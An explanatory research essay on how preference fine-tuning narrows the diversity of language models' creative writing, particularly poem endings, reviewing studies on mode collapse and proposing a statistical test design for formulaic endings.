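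For poetry, the most relevant evidence is Porter and Machery's 2024 study, in which non-expert readers rated ChatGPT's poems above those of famous poets on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the simpler poems were easier for these readers to understand. If similar readers supplied the comparisons for preference fine-tuning, their choices would push a model towards regular verse with an obvious meaning. However, the study doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of simplicity, and it doesn't test endings. Expert readers may push a model the other way, since the experts in *POEMetric* rated human poems above those of newer models.

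Human taste can't be the direct cause in every assistant, because people don't always supply the preferences. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3's DPO data came from Delta Learning, a method that pairs model answers of differing quality, and that the Instruct line added pairs judged by GPT models. The GPT judges may have absorbed a human liking for the familiar, but the HelpSteer test can't establish that. So the theory about human raters applies only indirectly to the models that provide the clearest measurements of narrowing at DPO.

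### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno approached the question through the training data. They identified a core list of 11 words that best characterised their 20,000 stories: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations (including keeper and clockmaker), and "lighthouse". At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

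The obvious explanation is that the models' training data contained many such stories. Hamilton and Mimno checked this with Olmo 3, whose training data are public. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Text | "Elias" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| The models' stories | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Published novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the later training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |

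Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later training data contain any of the 11 words. The share containing them rises from 3.0% of the SFT stories to 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement learning stories. This fits the idea that preference fine-tuning spread the pattern, but most of the stories containing the words are in the SFT data, which is much larger.

Hamilton and Mimno's DPO figure also covers only the preferred answer in each pair. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs give DPO little basis for favouring them. Comparing the preferred and rejected stories would be a simple next test. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes their work as "end-to-end attribution" to the training documents, which is a stronger claim than Hamilton and Mimno make. They write that word frequency in the data can't explain the pattern, and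 they leave the cause open.

The sharpening formula shows how an uncommon choice can become common. Suppose the reference model sets 4% of its stories in a lighthouse and 1% in each of 96 other places. Raising these probabilities to the power of 3 and renormalizing them increases the lighthouse's share to 40%, because it was the most likely single setting. Whether this happened to Olmo depends on how its earlier checkpoints respond to the same short prompt, and Hamilton and Mimno didn't test that.

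The type of prompt probably matters too. Much of the fiction in Olmo's later training data is fan fiction or has adult content, and users who want such stories usually name the characters or the situation. A bare request to "write a story" resembles few of those examples. The lighthouse stories are concentrated among the generic examples, so they could make up well over 4% of the examples relevant to a bare request. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material may also leave the model with the safest stories in its training data. They haven't tested this either.

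The same reasoning could apply to last lines. A closing image could dominate a model's poems without being common in published poetry, if it was the most likely ending for a general request and further training made it even more likely. To trace a stock ending, researchers would therefore need the earlier checkpoints as well as the training data.

### When fine-tuning adds variety

Skobelev and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no built-in tendency to make output too uniform. They measure uniformity with *R*, the chance that two of a model's outputs match divided by the chance that two human outputs match. Suppose that people end 80% of a certain kind of poem one way and 20% another, so two human endings match 68% of the time. A model that chooses each ending half the time has an *R* of 0.5/0.68, or 0.74, so it is too varied. A model that always chooses the first ending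 has an *R* of 1/0.68, or 1.47, so it is too uniform.

They show that the average result of training on limited data is

$$E[R]=1+\frac{V+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b}{C_{\text{human}}}$$

Here *p* is the list of human probabilities, *b* is the average error in the model's probabilities, *V* is the variation between training runs and $C_{\text{human}}$ is the human chance of a match. The first two terms in the numerator can only make the output more uniform, while the third can make it more or less uniform. For the model that splits its endings evenly, *b* is (−0.3, 0.3), so the squared error is 0.18 and the third term is −0.36. With no variation between runs, the formula gives 0.74 again.

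They also prove that the gap between the model's and the human chance of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. Close enough imitation therefore guarantees the right amount of variety. The guarantee means little for whole poems, because the gap can never be larger than 1 anyway. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, which puts the limit above 1.

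Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. At the start, three of the models gave answers that matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After about 3,000 examples, the typical result for every model on every survey was within 10% of the human level. Training on very small datasets could make answers match more often. The one model that had started near the human level rose to 2.2 times that level on one survey before it recovered. On the programming problems, all four models moved towards the human level, whether they started above or below it.

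These results make the base Olmo model's sixfold variance less puzzling, since a model can be more varied than people and then lose the excess when it learns from examples. They don't show that the same method works for fiction. Choosing an answer from a short list is much easier to imitate than writing a poem, and all four models had already been instruction-tuned. The method also needs examples from the population whose variety the model is meant to match. Fine-tuning on poems by hundreds of poets might bring back a wide range of last lines, but if the poems all came from one chatbot, the model would learn that chatbot's range.

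More data won't solve the problem with preferences in the same way. If 55% of raters prefer the consoling ending, a million comparisons will measure that 55% more precisely than a thousand, but with a β of 0.1 the ideal model will still use the ending in 88% of its poems.

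## Is the missing variety lost or only unused?

A tuned model that ends most of its poems on a consoling note may have lost the ability to write other endings, or it may still be able to write them but seldom do so. A sample of ten poems would look the same in either case. The difference affects which remedies could work, because a better prompt can bring out endings that a model rarely uses but can't restore ones it has lost.

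Matthews and Hamilton argue that models "can produce diverse content, yet they avoid doing so", and therefore call them lazy rather than collapsed. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so no ending is strictly lost. In practice, an ending is lost if no realistic number of samples and no reasonable request would produce it.

### What would tell them apart

One test is to take a very large sample. If a model uses an ending with probability *p* in each poem, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* poems is

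$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

An ending that occurs once in 10,000 poems has a 1% chance of appearing among 100 poems, but a 99.9% chance of appearing among the roughly 70,000 that each model wrote for Matthews and Hamilton. If an ending never appears in *n* poems, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 poems and about 1 in 23,000 for 70,000. A large sample can therefore prove that a model still produces an ending, but if the ending doesn't appear, the sample can only put an upper limit on its rate. Top-p sampling makes even that limit less reliable, because it may cut off an ending to which the model still assigns some probability.

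The long tail of rare words and rhymes in Matthews and Hamilton's poems is evidence of this kind, though we can learn little about endings from it. Some of the variety came from the prompts, since a poem about prison uses different words from a poem about the sea. A better test for endings would be to sample thousands of poems from a single prompt.

Researchers could also measure the probability that a model gives to endings by human poets. Let *u* be an unusual human ending and *c* a conventional ending for the same poem. The effect of tuning on the unusual one, relative to the conventional one, is

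$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(u)}{p_{\text{base}}(u)}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(c)}{p_{\text{base}}(c)}$$

A Δ of −2.3 means the unusual ending has become ten times less likely in relative terms, so a patient user would still find it. At −23, it has become ten billion times less likely. Matthews and Hamilton didn't run this test, which requires access to the probabilities of both the base and the tuned model.

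Explicit requests are easier to try. They don't change the model's weights, so the model could already produce whatever it writes in response. But when a user asks for a poem that ends with a bus timetable, the variety comes from the user.

Retraining is the hardest test to interpret, because it can either uncover an ability or teach one. The source of the training examples helps show which happened. A model that becomes more varied after training on its own outputs probably had much of that variety already, but one that needed thousands of human-written poems may have learned it from them.

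### Why temperature is a poor test

Raising the temperature is the obvious way to look for unused endings, but it affects every token, not just the few that decide how a poem ends. Suppose one token decides between a consoling ending (95%) and a bleak one (5%), and that at each of the poem's 200 tokens, one sensible choice has a probability of 99% and a thousand nonsensical ones share the remaining 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the share of bleak endings from 5% to about 8%, but it also increases the expected number of nonsensical tokens from 2 to 13.

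Experiments show that raising the temperature does little to restore variety after preference tuning and can reduce quality. In June 2026, D K and Hatzel reported results for stories by three Olmo 3 checkpoints at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. As the temperature rose, the share of comparisons in which the judge matched two stories by the same checkpoint fell from 99.2% to 76.9% for the one that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The share hardly changed for the checkpoints after DPO and reinforcement learning, and top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that higher temperatures sharply reduced the quality of random character descriptions from Llama 3.1 8B.

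D K and Hatzel didn't test temperatures above 1.0, but *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the narrowing persists at high temperatures in tasks such as story completion. The chat template causes some of the narrowing, and removing it doesn't change the weights, so any variety that returns without it was unused. The failure of high temperatures to restore variety is much weaker evidence that it is lost, because raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of all tokens indiscriminately.

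### Asking for five poems instead of one

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method that asks a model for several answers at once, each with its probability. Zhang and colleagues reason that a request for one poem brings out the most typical poem, while the most typical response to a request for a range of poems is a varied set. A stricter version asks only for answers with a stated probability below some threshold, such as 10%. Lowering the threshold makes the answers more varied.

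In one example, the model was asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". When asked directly three times, it always wrote about a woman called Elara vanishing from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote one story in which a friend emails to say he is moving to Patagonia, one in which the last star in the universe goes out, and one in which a DJ collapses behind his turntables.

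For the main test, they drew 30 responses to each of 100 prompts for poems, for stories and for jokes, five responses per request. Diversity, measured by embeddings, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct prompts. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Five at a time | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
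| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The poems became more varied, but were still closer to "somewhat similar" than to "somewhat dissimilar". An AI judge rated them comparable in quality to poems from other prompts. The basic method did lower quality somewhat, though less in larger models, where versions that added reasoning or several turns of conversation improved it.

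The strongest evidence for unused variety comes from the checkpoints of Tulu 3. After DPO, poems written from direct prompts had only 24% of the base model's diversity, while poems written with verbalized sampling had 67%. Changing the prompt therefore recovered more than half of the missing diversity. The rest may be lost, or some of it may have been incoherent text that isn't worth recovering.

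These scores could miss repetition across requests. Suppose a model returned the same five poems in each of six requests. Only 75 of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 poems would match, so the average distance would still suggest variety, even though the effective number of poems would be five. Anyone using this method to test endings should count the types of ending across separate requests.

Asking for probabilities may also matter less than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. On simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. Neither request changes the model's weights, so the success of either one is evidence that the model could already produce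 those answers.

### Asking for something different

A negative prompt tells the model what to avoid. D K and Hatzel tried a demanding version in which models took turns writing stories. Each model received all the earlier stories and an instruction to make the next one as different from them as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but they were generally still more like each other than like other models' stories. Stories from all the models also remained much closer to each other than to human stories.

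This is the best evidence against the idea that the variety is merely unused, since the models were given both the instruction and examples to avoid. But the judge only chose which of two stories was closer to a third. The instruction could have spread the models' stories further apart and still left them closer to each other than to the human stories, in which case the judge's choices would hardly have changed.

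Models can also give stock answers when asked for variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) asked models for words as unrelated to each other as possible and found that, on average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its answers. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families. Adjusting the models' weights to encourage divergent thinking cut the top ten words' share by 10.2 percentage points.

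D K and Hatzel didn't test a specific ban, such as "do not end on hope". Such a ban gives the model a clear rule, like the instructions about line endings that worked well for Korean poetry. But even if the model followed the ban perfectly, variety might not increase much. In the earlier example of 100 poems by a tuned model, 60 had the same type of ending. If the model stopped using that type and kept the others in proportion, the effective number of types would rise only from 2.4 to 3.2, compared with 20 for the base model.

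Criticizing a particular ending can produce an alternative. In March 2026, for the essay *Human Perception at a Red Light*, Gwern Branwen had GPT-5.4 Pro rewrite a contemporary poem about AI. One version alternates a car's messages with the driver's thoughts and ends "I go, and keep the weather, not the map," which Branwen found too tidy. A critique generated by another model, Kimi K2.5 Thinking, described the neat conclusion as "a default, not a necessity" and proposed breaking off at "I—", which is anti-closure by Barbara Herrnstein Smith's standard. This is a single hand-picked case, and Kimi hadn't written the poem, but it shows that at least one tuned model could supply an open ending when the discussion turned to endings.

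### Training on the model's own rare answers

Ordinary DPO contrasts the answer that scores highest with the one that scores lowest. Lanchantin and colleagues changed how the pairs are chosen. Their method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and sets aside a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. It then prefers the most unusual answer in the high group and rejects the most common answer in the low group:

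$$y_c=\arg\max_{y\in Y_{\text{high}}}D(y),\qquad y_r=\arg\min_{y\in Y_{\text{low}}}D(y)$$

*D* is any measure of how unusual an answer is, such as its improbability under the model. The setting ρ controls how wide the groups are. When ρ is 0%, the method is the same as DPO, and when it is 50%, every answer belongs to one of the two groups.

The reported 74.6% gain in story diversity over DPO is for lists of five keywords, not for stories, and came with a 6.4% fall in quality. The gains for full stories were smaller. The researchers gave the keywords to the original Llama model and had it write sixteen one-paragraph stories per title:

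| Source of the keywords | Different words per title | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At ρ = 30%, the stories had 15% more different words than with DPO, at a cost of about 2% in quality.

This supports the "unused" reading in two ways. The preferred keywords in training came from Llama's own samples, so DivPO mostly made existing possibilities more likely. The same original Llama then wrote the stories in every row, so its vocabulary became more varied only because its starting points did. The study doesn't show whether the endings varied more. Since *D* can be any measure, a developer could test this by preferring good poems with the rarest type of ending.

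Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, instead added deviation, or how much a text differs from others written for the same prompt, to the training objective of DPO and a related method. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the researchers calculated deviation from the cosine distances between embeddings. Including it makes the model learn more from good examples that are also unusual. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, was as diverse as a human-created dataset and close to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in quality. This is a larger success than DivPO's, but weaker evidence that the model already had the variety, because the model can learn from texts it didn't write.

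Other methods try to recover variety from the base model. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught a tuned model to insert a special marker that switches it to a looser style, like a base model's. Annotators found its stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases, and quality did not suffer. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* describes training a base model further on creative writing, then adding back an adjustable fraction of the difference between the original tuned and base weights to restore its ability to follow instructions. Measuring the variety of endings at several fractions would show how quickly it falls as more of the difference is added back.

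Preference training usually rewards each text on its own. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead score whole sets of answers, rewarding semantic diversity and quality together. In the simplest case, two answers with similarity *s* have a diversity score of 1 − *s*², so identical answers score zero.

All these methods depend on how they define difference. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and types of opening still become less varied when developers use training methods designed to preserve diversity. The usual measures, based on words and embeddings, can miss such patterns. Types of ending are similar, so a retrained model could pass a standard diversity test and still end every story with consolation.

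### Fine-tuning on books

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 writers, nearly all from leading American writing programmes, with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The models worked first with instructions and examples in the prompt, and then after further training on each author's complete works. The writers also judged the passages without knowing who had produced them. They preferred the human version 82.7% of the time when the models had only prompts, but preferred the AI version 62% of the time after the further training. Lay judges preferred the AI versions in both cases.

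Prompting failed to bring out writing that experts preferred, and retraining succeeded. But retraining also gave the model a great deal of new information about each author, so its success may not mean the ability was missing before. In the University of Michigan School of Information interview *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it*, one of the researchers says that the model still struggled with Tony Tulathimutte, partly because he has written fewer books. The model seems to have had too little of his writing to learn from.

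The study measured preference and fidelity to an author's style, not diversity. A model that imitates one novelist very well could still produce little variety, since it may acquire that novelist's favourite way of ending. Fifty such models, each trained on a different author, would vary as a group, as the authors do.

### One poem, 2022 to 2025

Branwen's *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard* preserves successive models' attempts to finish William Empson's poem "This Last Pain" from its first two stanzas. Branwen argues that RLHF destroyed models' creative writing for a few years before it recovered in late 2024 and 2025. He attributes the recovery mainly to reasoning models being able to revise their work and to developers starting to address mode collapse directly, and to a lesser extent to larger models.

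The drafts from davinci-001, which Branwen treats as a base model, drift into made-up scholarship and poems by other people. One stops after giving the lines "He has no hope. He has no fear." twice. By contrast, seven of the ten drafts from the RLHF model text-davinci-003 end on love, hope, joy, peace of mind or heavenly light, as in "If we but trust, and let love grow." Only two of the eight drafts by ChatGPT-3.5 end hopefully, and most of the others stay with Empson's image of a locked door or an unreachable happiness. The sentimentality that Branwen complains of therefore dominates the endings of text-davinci-003 but not those of ChatGPT-3.5.

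The 2025 drafts are much more inventive, with extended metaphors drawn from cameras, arches and damaged manuscripts. The one Branwen chose to revise ends, "The beam is sharpest far away." But the comparison is hardly fair to the older models, because the 2025 prompt asked for ten different directions, criticism of each and repeated revision. Branwen also pooled 18 candidates from four models, then had the models help pick the best.

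Better poems aren't necessarily more varied, and the newer models also seem to have memorized the original. Empson ends it by telling the reader to "feign" a belief and "learn a style from a despair". Of the 18 candidates, 13 use "feign", and three mention building or constructing a style.

The 2025 drafts show that a tuned model can write something other than consolation when the prompt requires it to search for alternatives, but they don't show what earlier models could have done. Branwen could not prompt the 2022 models out of their blandness, which is slight evidence that those models could not produce the alternatives.

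### Lazy or collapsed?

The missing variety in these models' words and ideas is better described as unused than lost. Prompting alone recovered much of the missing diversity in Tulu 3, and DivPO increased variety using the model's own samples. The default output, which is what most users get, is still collapsed.

It is less clear whether variety in larger patterns is lost or only unused. Stories remained alike even when models were explicitly told to make them differ, and emotional arcs narrowed even under training meant to prevent it. Endings are probably more like these patterns than like vocabulary. The open ending proposed for the car poem shows that some alternatives survive, but there is no count of them. We can reasonably assume that many endings are available but unused, but not that a simple request will restore the full range.

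A detector should avoid describing an ending as lost just because it didn't find it:

| What the samples contain | What to report |
|---|---|
| The ending appears, but less often than in human poems | "Underused", with both rates |
| It appears only on request | "Unused by default", with the request and its success rate |
| It appears only after retraining | "Recovered or learned", with the source of the training texts |
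| It never appears | "Not found", with the number of poems and the upper limit on its rate |

Results from default prompts should stay separate from results obtained by asking for variety, because a model that can write twenty kinds of ending on request may still give nearly everyone the same one by default.

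## How should a test for formulaic endings be designed?

A good test would compare poem endings across several checkpoints of one model, and also compare them with lines from the middle of the same poems and with endings by human poets. No published study appears to do all of this, but research groups have used most of the parts separately. The design proposed below draws mainly on their methods. Nobody has tried it as a whole, and its sample sizes are suggestions.

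### Generating the poems

Olmo 3 suits the test because its developers released the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Open weights also let other groups repeat the work. By the time Schaeffer and colleagues went back to check the wording of one prompt, providers had withdrawn two of the fifteen commercial models in the study.

The prompts should pair every poetic form with every subject, as Matthews and Hamilton did, so that no single form or subject can explain the result. Four forms (free verse, blank verse, rhymed quatrains and Shakespearean sonnets) and 50 subjects give 200 combinations. Haiku are unsuitable because three lines leave no room for a middle separate from the ending.

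Each combination needs several wordings, since wording can change how varied a model's writing seems. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in six ways. When the prompt cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of the variety within each model's answers rose by 66%. The effective number of ideas, pooled across the models, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Three plain wordings, fixed in advance, would be enough if the researchers report the results for each one.

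They should then draw about ten poems per prompt. With 600 prompts, this makes 6,000 poems per checkpoint.

### Prompting the base model and the assistants

Base models and assistants normally receive different prompts, so a difference in prompting could look like an effect of training. *Narrative Flattening* checked this by putting a plain-text instruction before the stories given to the base model. For *New Yorker* stories, the instruction reduced the variance of the base model's style from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level. The final checkpoint's variance was 0.37 times the human level, so the instruction alone could account for almost nine-tenths of the apparent drop. (These figures come from a separate calculation and differ from those for the main experiment.) The instruction made little difference for the other two collections, so researchers can't subtract a standard correction.

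The chat template itself can make a model's stories more alike. Yun and colleagues had five tuned models complete short stories with and without the template. On one widely used set of story openings, each model's completions of the same opening were 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart without it.

The main comparison should therefore give all four checkpoints the same plain-text instruction. A second run should give the three tuned checkpoints their usual template, because that is what users get. Narrowing is good evidence that training changed the endings only if it appears in the plain-text run. The two runs need 42,000 poems in total. Matthews and Hamilton used 1,527 GPU-hours for 1.1 million poems, so at the same rate the two runs would take about 60 GPU-hours, although large checkpoints would need more.

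### Sampling settings

Every checkpoint should use the same sampling settings, although shared settings can still bias the comparison. For example, Karouzos and colleagues sampled their base model at a temperature of 0.6 to match the other checkpoints, but its developers recommend 1.0.

A temperature of 1 without top-p is the best main setting, because the samples then come from the model's own probabilities. The researchers should repeat part of the test at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p. If the range of endings narrows at only one setting, they can't confidently attribute the narrowing to training.

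### Choosing the human poems

The human poems should match the model's in form, length and, as far as possible, period. If a model ended its sonnets the way Victorian poets did, its endings would look unusual compared with those of postwar poems but not with those of Victorian ones. Heuser sampled 1,000 poems from each half-century of poets' births, which makes such a difference visible.

The choice of human texts can even reverse the result. In *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, every model scored as more diverse than the human reference texts. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) also found that AI texts varied more within genres than human texts did. In Li and colleagues' study, the final checkpoint produced a smaller share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity than human writers did. The gap was 20 percentage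 points for *The New Yorker* but only 6 or 7 for the other collections. A test should therefore use at least two sets of human texts, one by published poets and one by amateurs, and report the results for both.

Poems published before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are a safer human baseline than newly commissioned ones, which language models may have written. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from crowd workers, but dropped the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

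### One model against many poets

Comparing 6,000 poems by one model with 6,000 poems by thousands of people is a poor test, because almost any single writer would look repetitive in that comparison. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises a text annotation study for a similar mismatch. The study compared one model's consistency across two runs with the agreement between two people.

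Comparing checkpoints avoids the problem, because each is a single model. For the human comparison, the researchers also need poets who each wrote at least a hundred suitable poems. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* couldn't make the equivalent comparison for fiction, because few authors appeared more than once in its collection of prize nominees. The comparison should be easier for poetry, since a collected edition may contain several hundred poems.

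The comparison with many poets is still worth reporting, because models can lack the collective diversity of human authors, as D K and Hatzel concluded about stories. A model whose endings were as varied as one ordinary poet's would pass a comparison with individual poets, but that would be too little variety if millions of people got their poems from the model.

### Finding where each poem ends

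The software has to remove closing remarks, titles and other text that isn't part of the poem. Matthews and Hamilton had to clean 38.7% of their poems, and the most common addition was a title (28.6%). If a checkpoint followed 40% of its poems with an offer to revise them, and the software treated those offers as endings, at least 16% of pairs would match (0.4²) and the effective number of types could not exceed about six, however varied the poems were. The software could also mistake a leftover title for the first line and miss an ending that returns to the opening. Someone should check a few hundred of the cleaned poems by hand.

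A poem that reaches the length limit breaks off mid-thought, which a coder could mistake for anti-closure. The researchers should discard these poems and report how many they discarded from each checkpoint.

If a base model keeps writing after its poem ends, a rule could cut the text at the first new title or paragraph of prose, and someone should check the cuts by hand. Misplaced cuts would probably add odd endings to the base model's set and so exaggerate the effect of tuning.

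Memorised poems can also cause a false positive. *GhazalBench* (2026) tested whether models could complete well-known verse, and GPT-5.2 scored 44.5% on the Persian poet Hafez without any hints. If a base model recites human poems and tuning makes it stop, the variety of its endings could fall even though its own writing hasn't changed. Heuser could filter completions by comparing them with the original poem, but poems written on request have to be checked against a large collection of human verse.

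From each remaining poem, the software takes the last two lines as the ending window.

### Coding without knowing the source

Coders shouldn't know which poems were written by humans. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) concerns attribution bias, the tendency of both people and AI to judge literary style by its supposed author. A coder who expects chatbots to be sentimental may label a line as consoling when the same line would seem neutral in a book by a famous poet.

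Two people should code about 1,000 windows independently, and a language model can code the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that using language models to judge other models' text is circular, because the judges rate text like their own more highly, and that ratings change with the prompt and the choice of judge. The coding model should therefore come from a different family than the models that wrote the poems. Researchers should also measure its agreement with the human coders separately for each source, since a model that makes more mistakes on human poems could create a false difference between sources.

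Some endings won't fit any category, and their number may vary between sources. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts, the share of answers that their labelling model couldn't assign to an idea rose from 20% to around 40%. This increase alone lowers the most common idea's share of all answers. The simplest safeguard is to calculate the results twice, once counting all unclassifiable endings as one type and once counting each as its own type.

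### The middle of the same poem

If a model's endings have become more alike, the rest of its poems may have too. To find out whether the endings changed more than the rest, researchers should code lines from the middle of the same poems in the same way.

The software can make a copy of each poem that stops at the end of the sentence nearest the midpoint. Coders then receive whole poems and shortened copies, unlabeled and in random order, and code the last two lines of each. This prevents them from finding more closure in a line just because they know it ends the poem. No coder should see both versions of a poem. The comparison must exclude features that the form dictates, such as the couplet at the end of a Shakespearean sonnet.

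Let *N* be the effective number of types. The following ratio compares how far endings and middles have narrowed:

$$K=\frac{N_{\text{end, base}}\,/\,N_{\text{end, tuned}}}{N_{\text{middle, base}}\,/\,N_{\text{middle, tuned}}}$$

These invented results show how to read it:

| Types at the end | Types in the middle | *K* | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 2.4 | 20 → 10 | 4.2 | Endings narrowed about four times as much |
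| 20 → 2.4 | 20 → 2.4 | 1 | The collapse is general |
| 20 → 10 | 20 → 2.4 | 0.24 | Endings kept more variety than middles |

The categories could produce a misleading *K*. If they describe only ways of ending a poem, coders might put 80% of the base model's middles under "none of these". The effective number of types in the middle would then start below 1.6 and have almost no room to fall, so the narrowing would seem confined to the endings. The researchers should first try the categories on a separate set of human poems, and revise them until the middles of those poems spread over roughly as many types as the endings do.

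Li and colleagues come closest to this control with their four cut points, but they didn't compare endings with middles. They did use each continuation as its own control in another way, by shuffling its sentences 200 times. Sentence order contributed 0.023 to their measure of uneven topic changes in the human texts and 0.005 in the final checkpoint's texts.

Coding the first two lines as well would add little work. Models are known to repeat their openings, so openings and endings might both lose more variety than the lines between them.

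### Resampling by prompt

The main result should be the match rate, which is the chance that two poems on different subjects have the same type of ending. Excluding pairs on the same subject prevents poems from counting as formulaic just because they were written for the same request. It is also fairer to human poets who wrote many poems on one subject.

Ten poems from one prompt don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. If *m* poems from each prompt have a correlation of ρ in some feature, such as whether they end on consolation, the effective sample size is

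$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten poems per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between poems from the same prompt, 6,000 poems provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. Treating every poem as independent would make the margin of error about half as wide as it should be and lead to false positives.

A bootstrap solves this by resampling whole prompts instead of individual poems. The software draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the poems from each, recalculates the match rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval, and the same procedure works for *K*. Prompts on the same subject should stay together, so the software should draw 50 subjects each time. For human poems, the unit should be the poet. Li and colleagues resampled whole stories for the same reason.

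A permutation test can then check whether the difference between two checkpoints could be due to chance. In each round, the software swaps the two checkpoints' labels for each subject with a probability of one-half, then recalculates the difference in match rate. After 10,000 rounds, the number Heuser used, the *p*-value is the share of rounds with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

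Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. Eight features at three stages of training make 24 tests. If tuning had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 71%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Li and colleagues applied, compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The match rate should be chosen as the single main result before anyone sees the poems.

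### Setting the threshold

With enough poems, a rise in the match rate from 5% to 6% would be statistically significant, but few readers would notice it. The threshold for calling endings formulaic should instead be based on the habits of individual human poets.

One way to set the threshold is to calculate match rates for 19 poets, using 100 poems from each, and take the highest. If a twentieth poet is no different from the others, the chance that this poet has the highest rate of all is 1 in 20, so the test would wrongly flag about 5% of such poets. With 99 poets instead of 19, it would wrongly flag about 1%.

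Suppose the 19 poets' match rates run from 4% to 14%. A model at 41% is far more repetitive than any of them, while a model at 12% is no more repetitive than some of them. The model's rate should also come from samples of 100 poems, so that chance affects both rates equally.

Each form needs its own threshold, because some requests leave little room for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a" would often give the same answer. Elegies may also tend to end alike, since many poets end them on consolation.

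Before using the test, researchers should try it on poems for which they know the answer. If they divide one checkpoint's poems into two random halves, the permutation test should find a difference only about 5% of the time. If they take a varied set of human poems and rewrite a third of the endings to use the same closing move, the test should detect it.

### What the test can't show

The test can't show that the poems are bad. Li and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the stories they measured, and Matthews and Hamilton make none about their poems. Even with a match rate of 41%, readers might prefer every one of the tuned model's endings to the base model's. To judge quality, the researchers would have to ask readers to rate the poems and to say whether they notice the repetition after reading ten or twenty.

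The test also can't identify what in the training caused the change. A difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints would point to the DPO stage, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the preferences from that of the choice of prompts or the model that wrote the answers. The result would also apply to only one model family. For a commercial model without public checkpoints, researchers could still compare its endings with its middles and with human endings, but they couldn't tell whether tuning had narrowed the model's endings.

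The test also can't identify the author of a single poem, because it measures repetition across a set and people use the same types of ending. Even if a model often ends poems on images like the light in an empty kitchen, a teacher who receives one such poem can't conclude that the student didn't write it.

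## Does a narrower style mean narrower behaviour?

Tuning often narrows both a model's style and its other behaviour, but neither reliably predicts the other. The amount of narrowing varies greatly between tasks, and sometimes one kind of variety grows while another shrinks. "Behaviour" here means what a model chooses, such as a move in a game, an opinion or a way to solve a problem, rather than how it words the result. The distinction isn't sharp, because ending a poem with consolation is a choice of both content and style.

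### Three different claims

Discussions of repetitive AI writing often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Common cause: the same training narrows style and other behaviour | Changing one part of the training, with everything else fixed, narrows both |
| Proxy: style and behaviour narrow together, so one can stand in for the other | A narrower style predicts narrower behaviour across many models, including when tuned models are compared only with each other |
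| Early warning: style narrows before behaviour does | Within a training run, a change in style improves forecasts of later behaviour |

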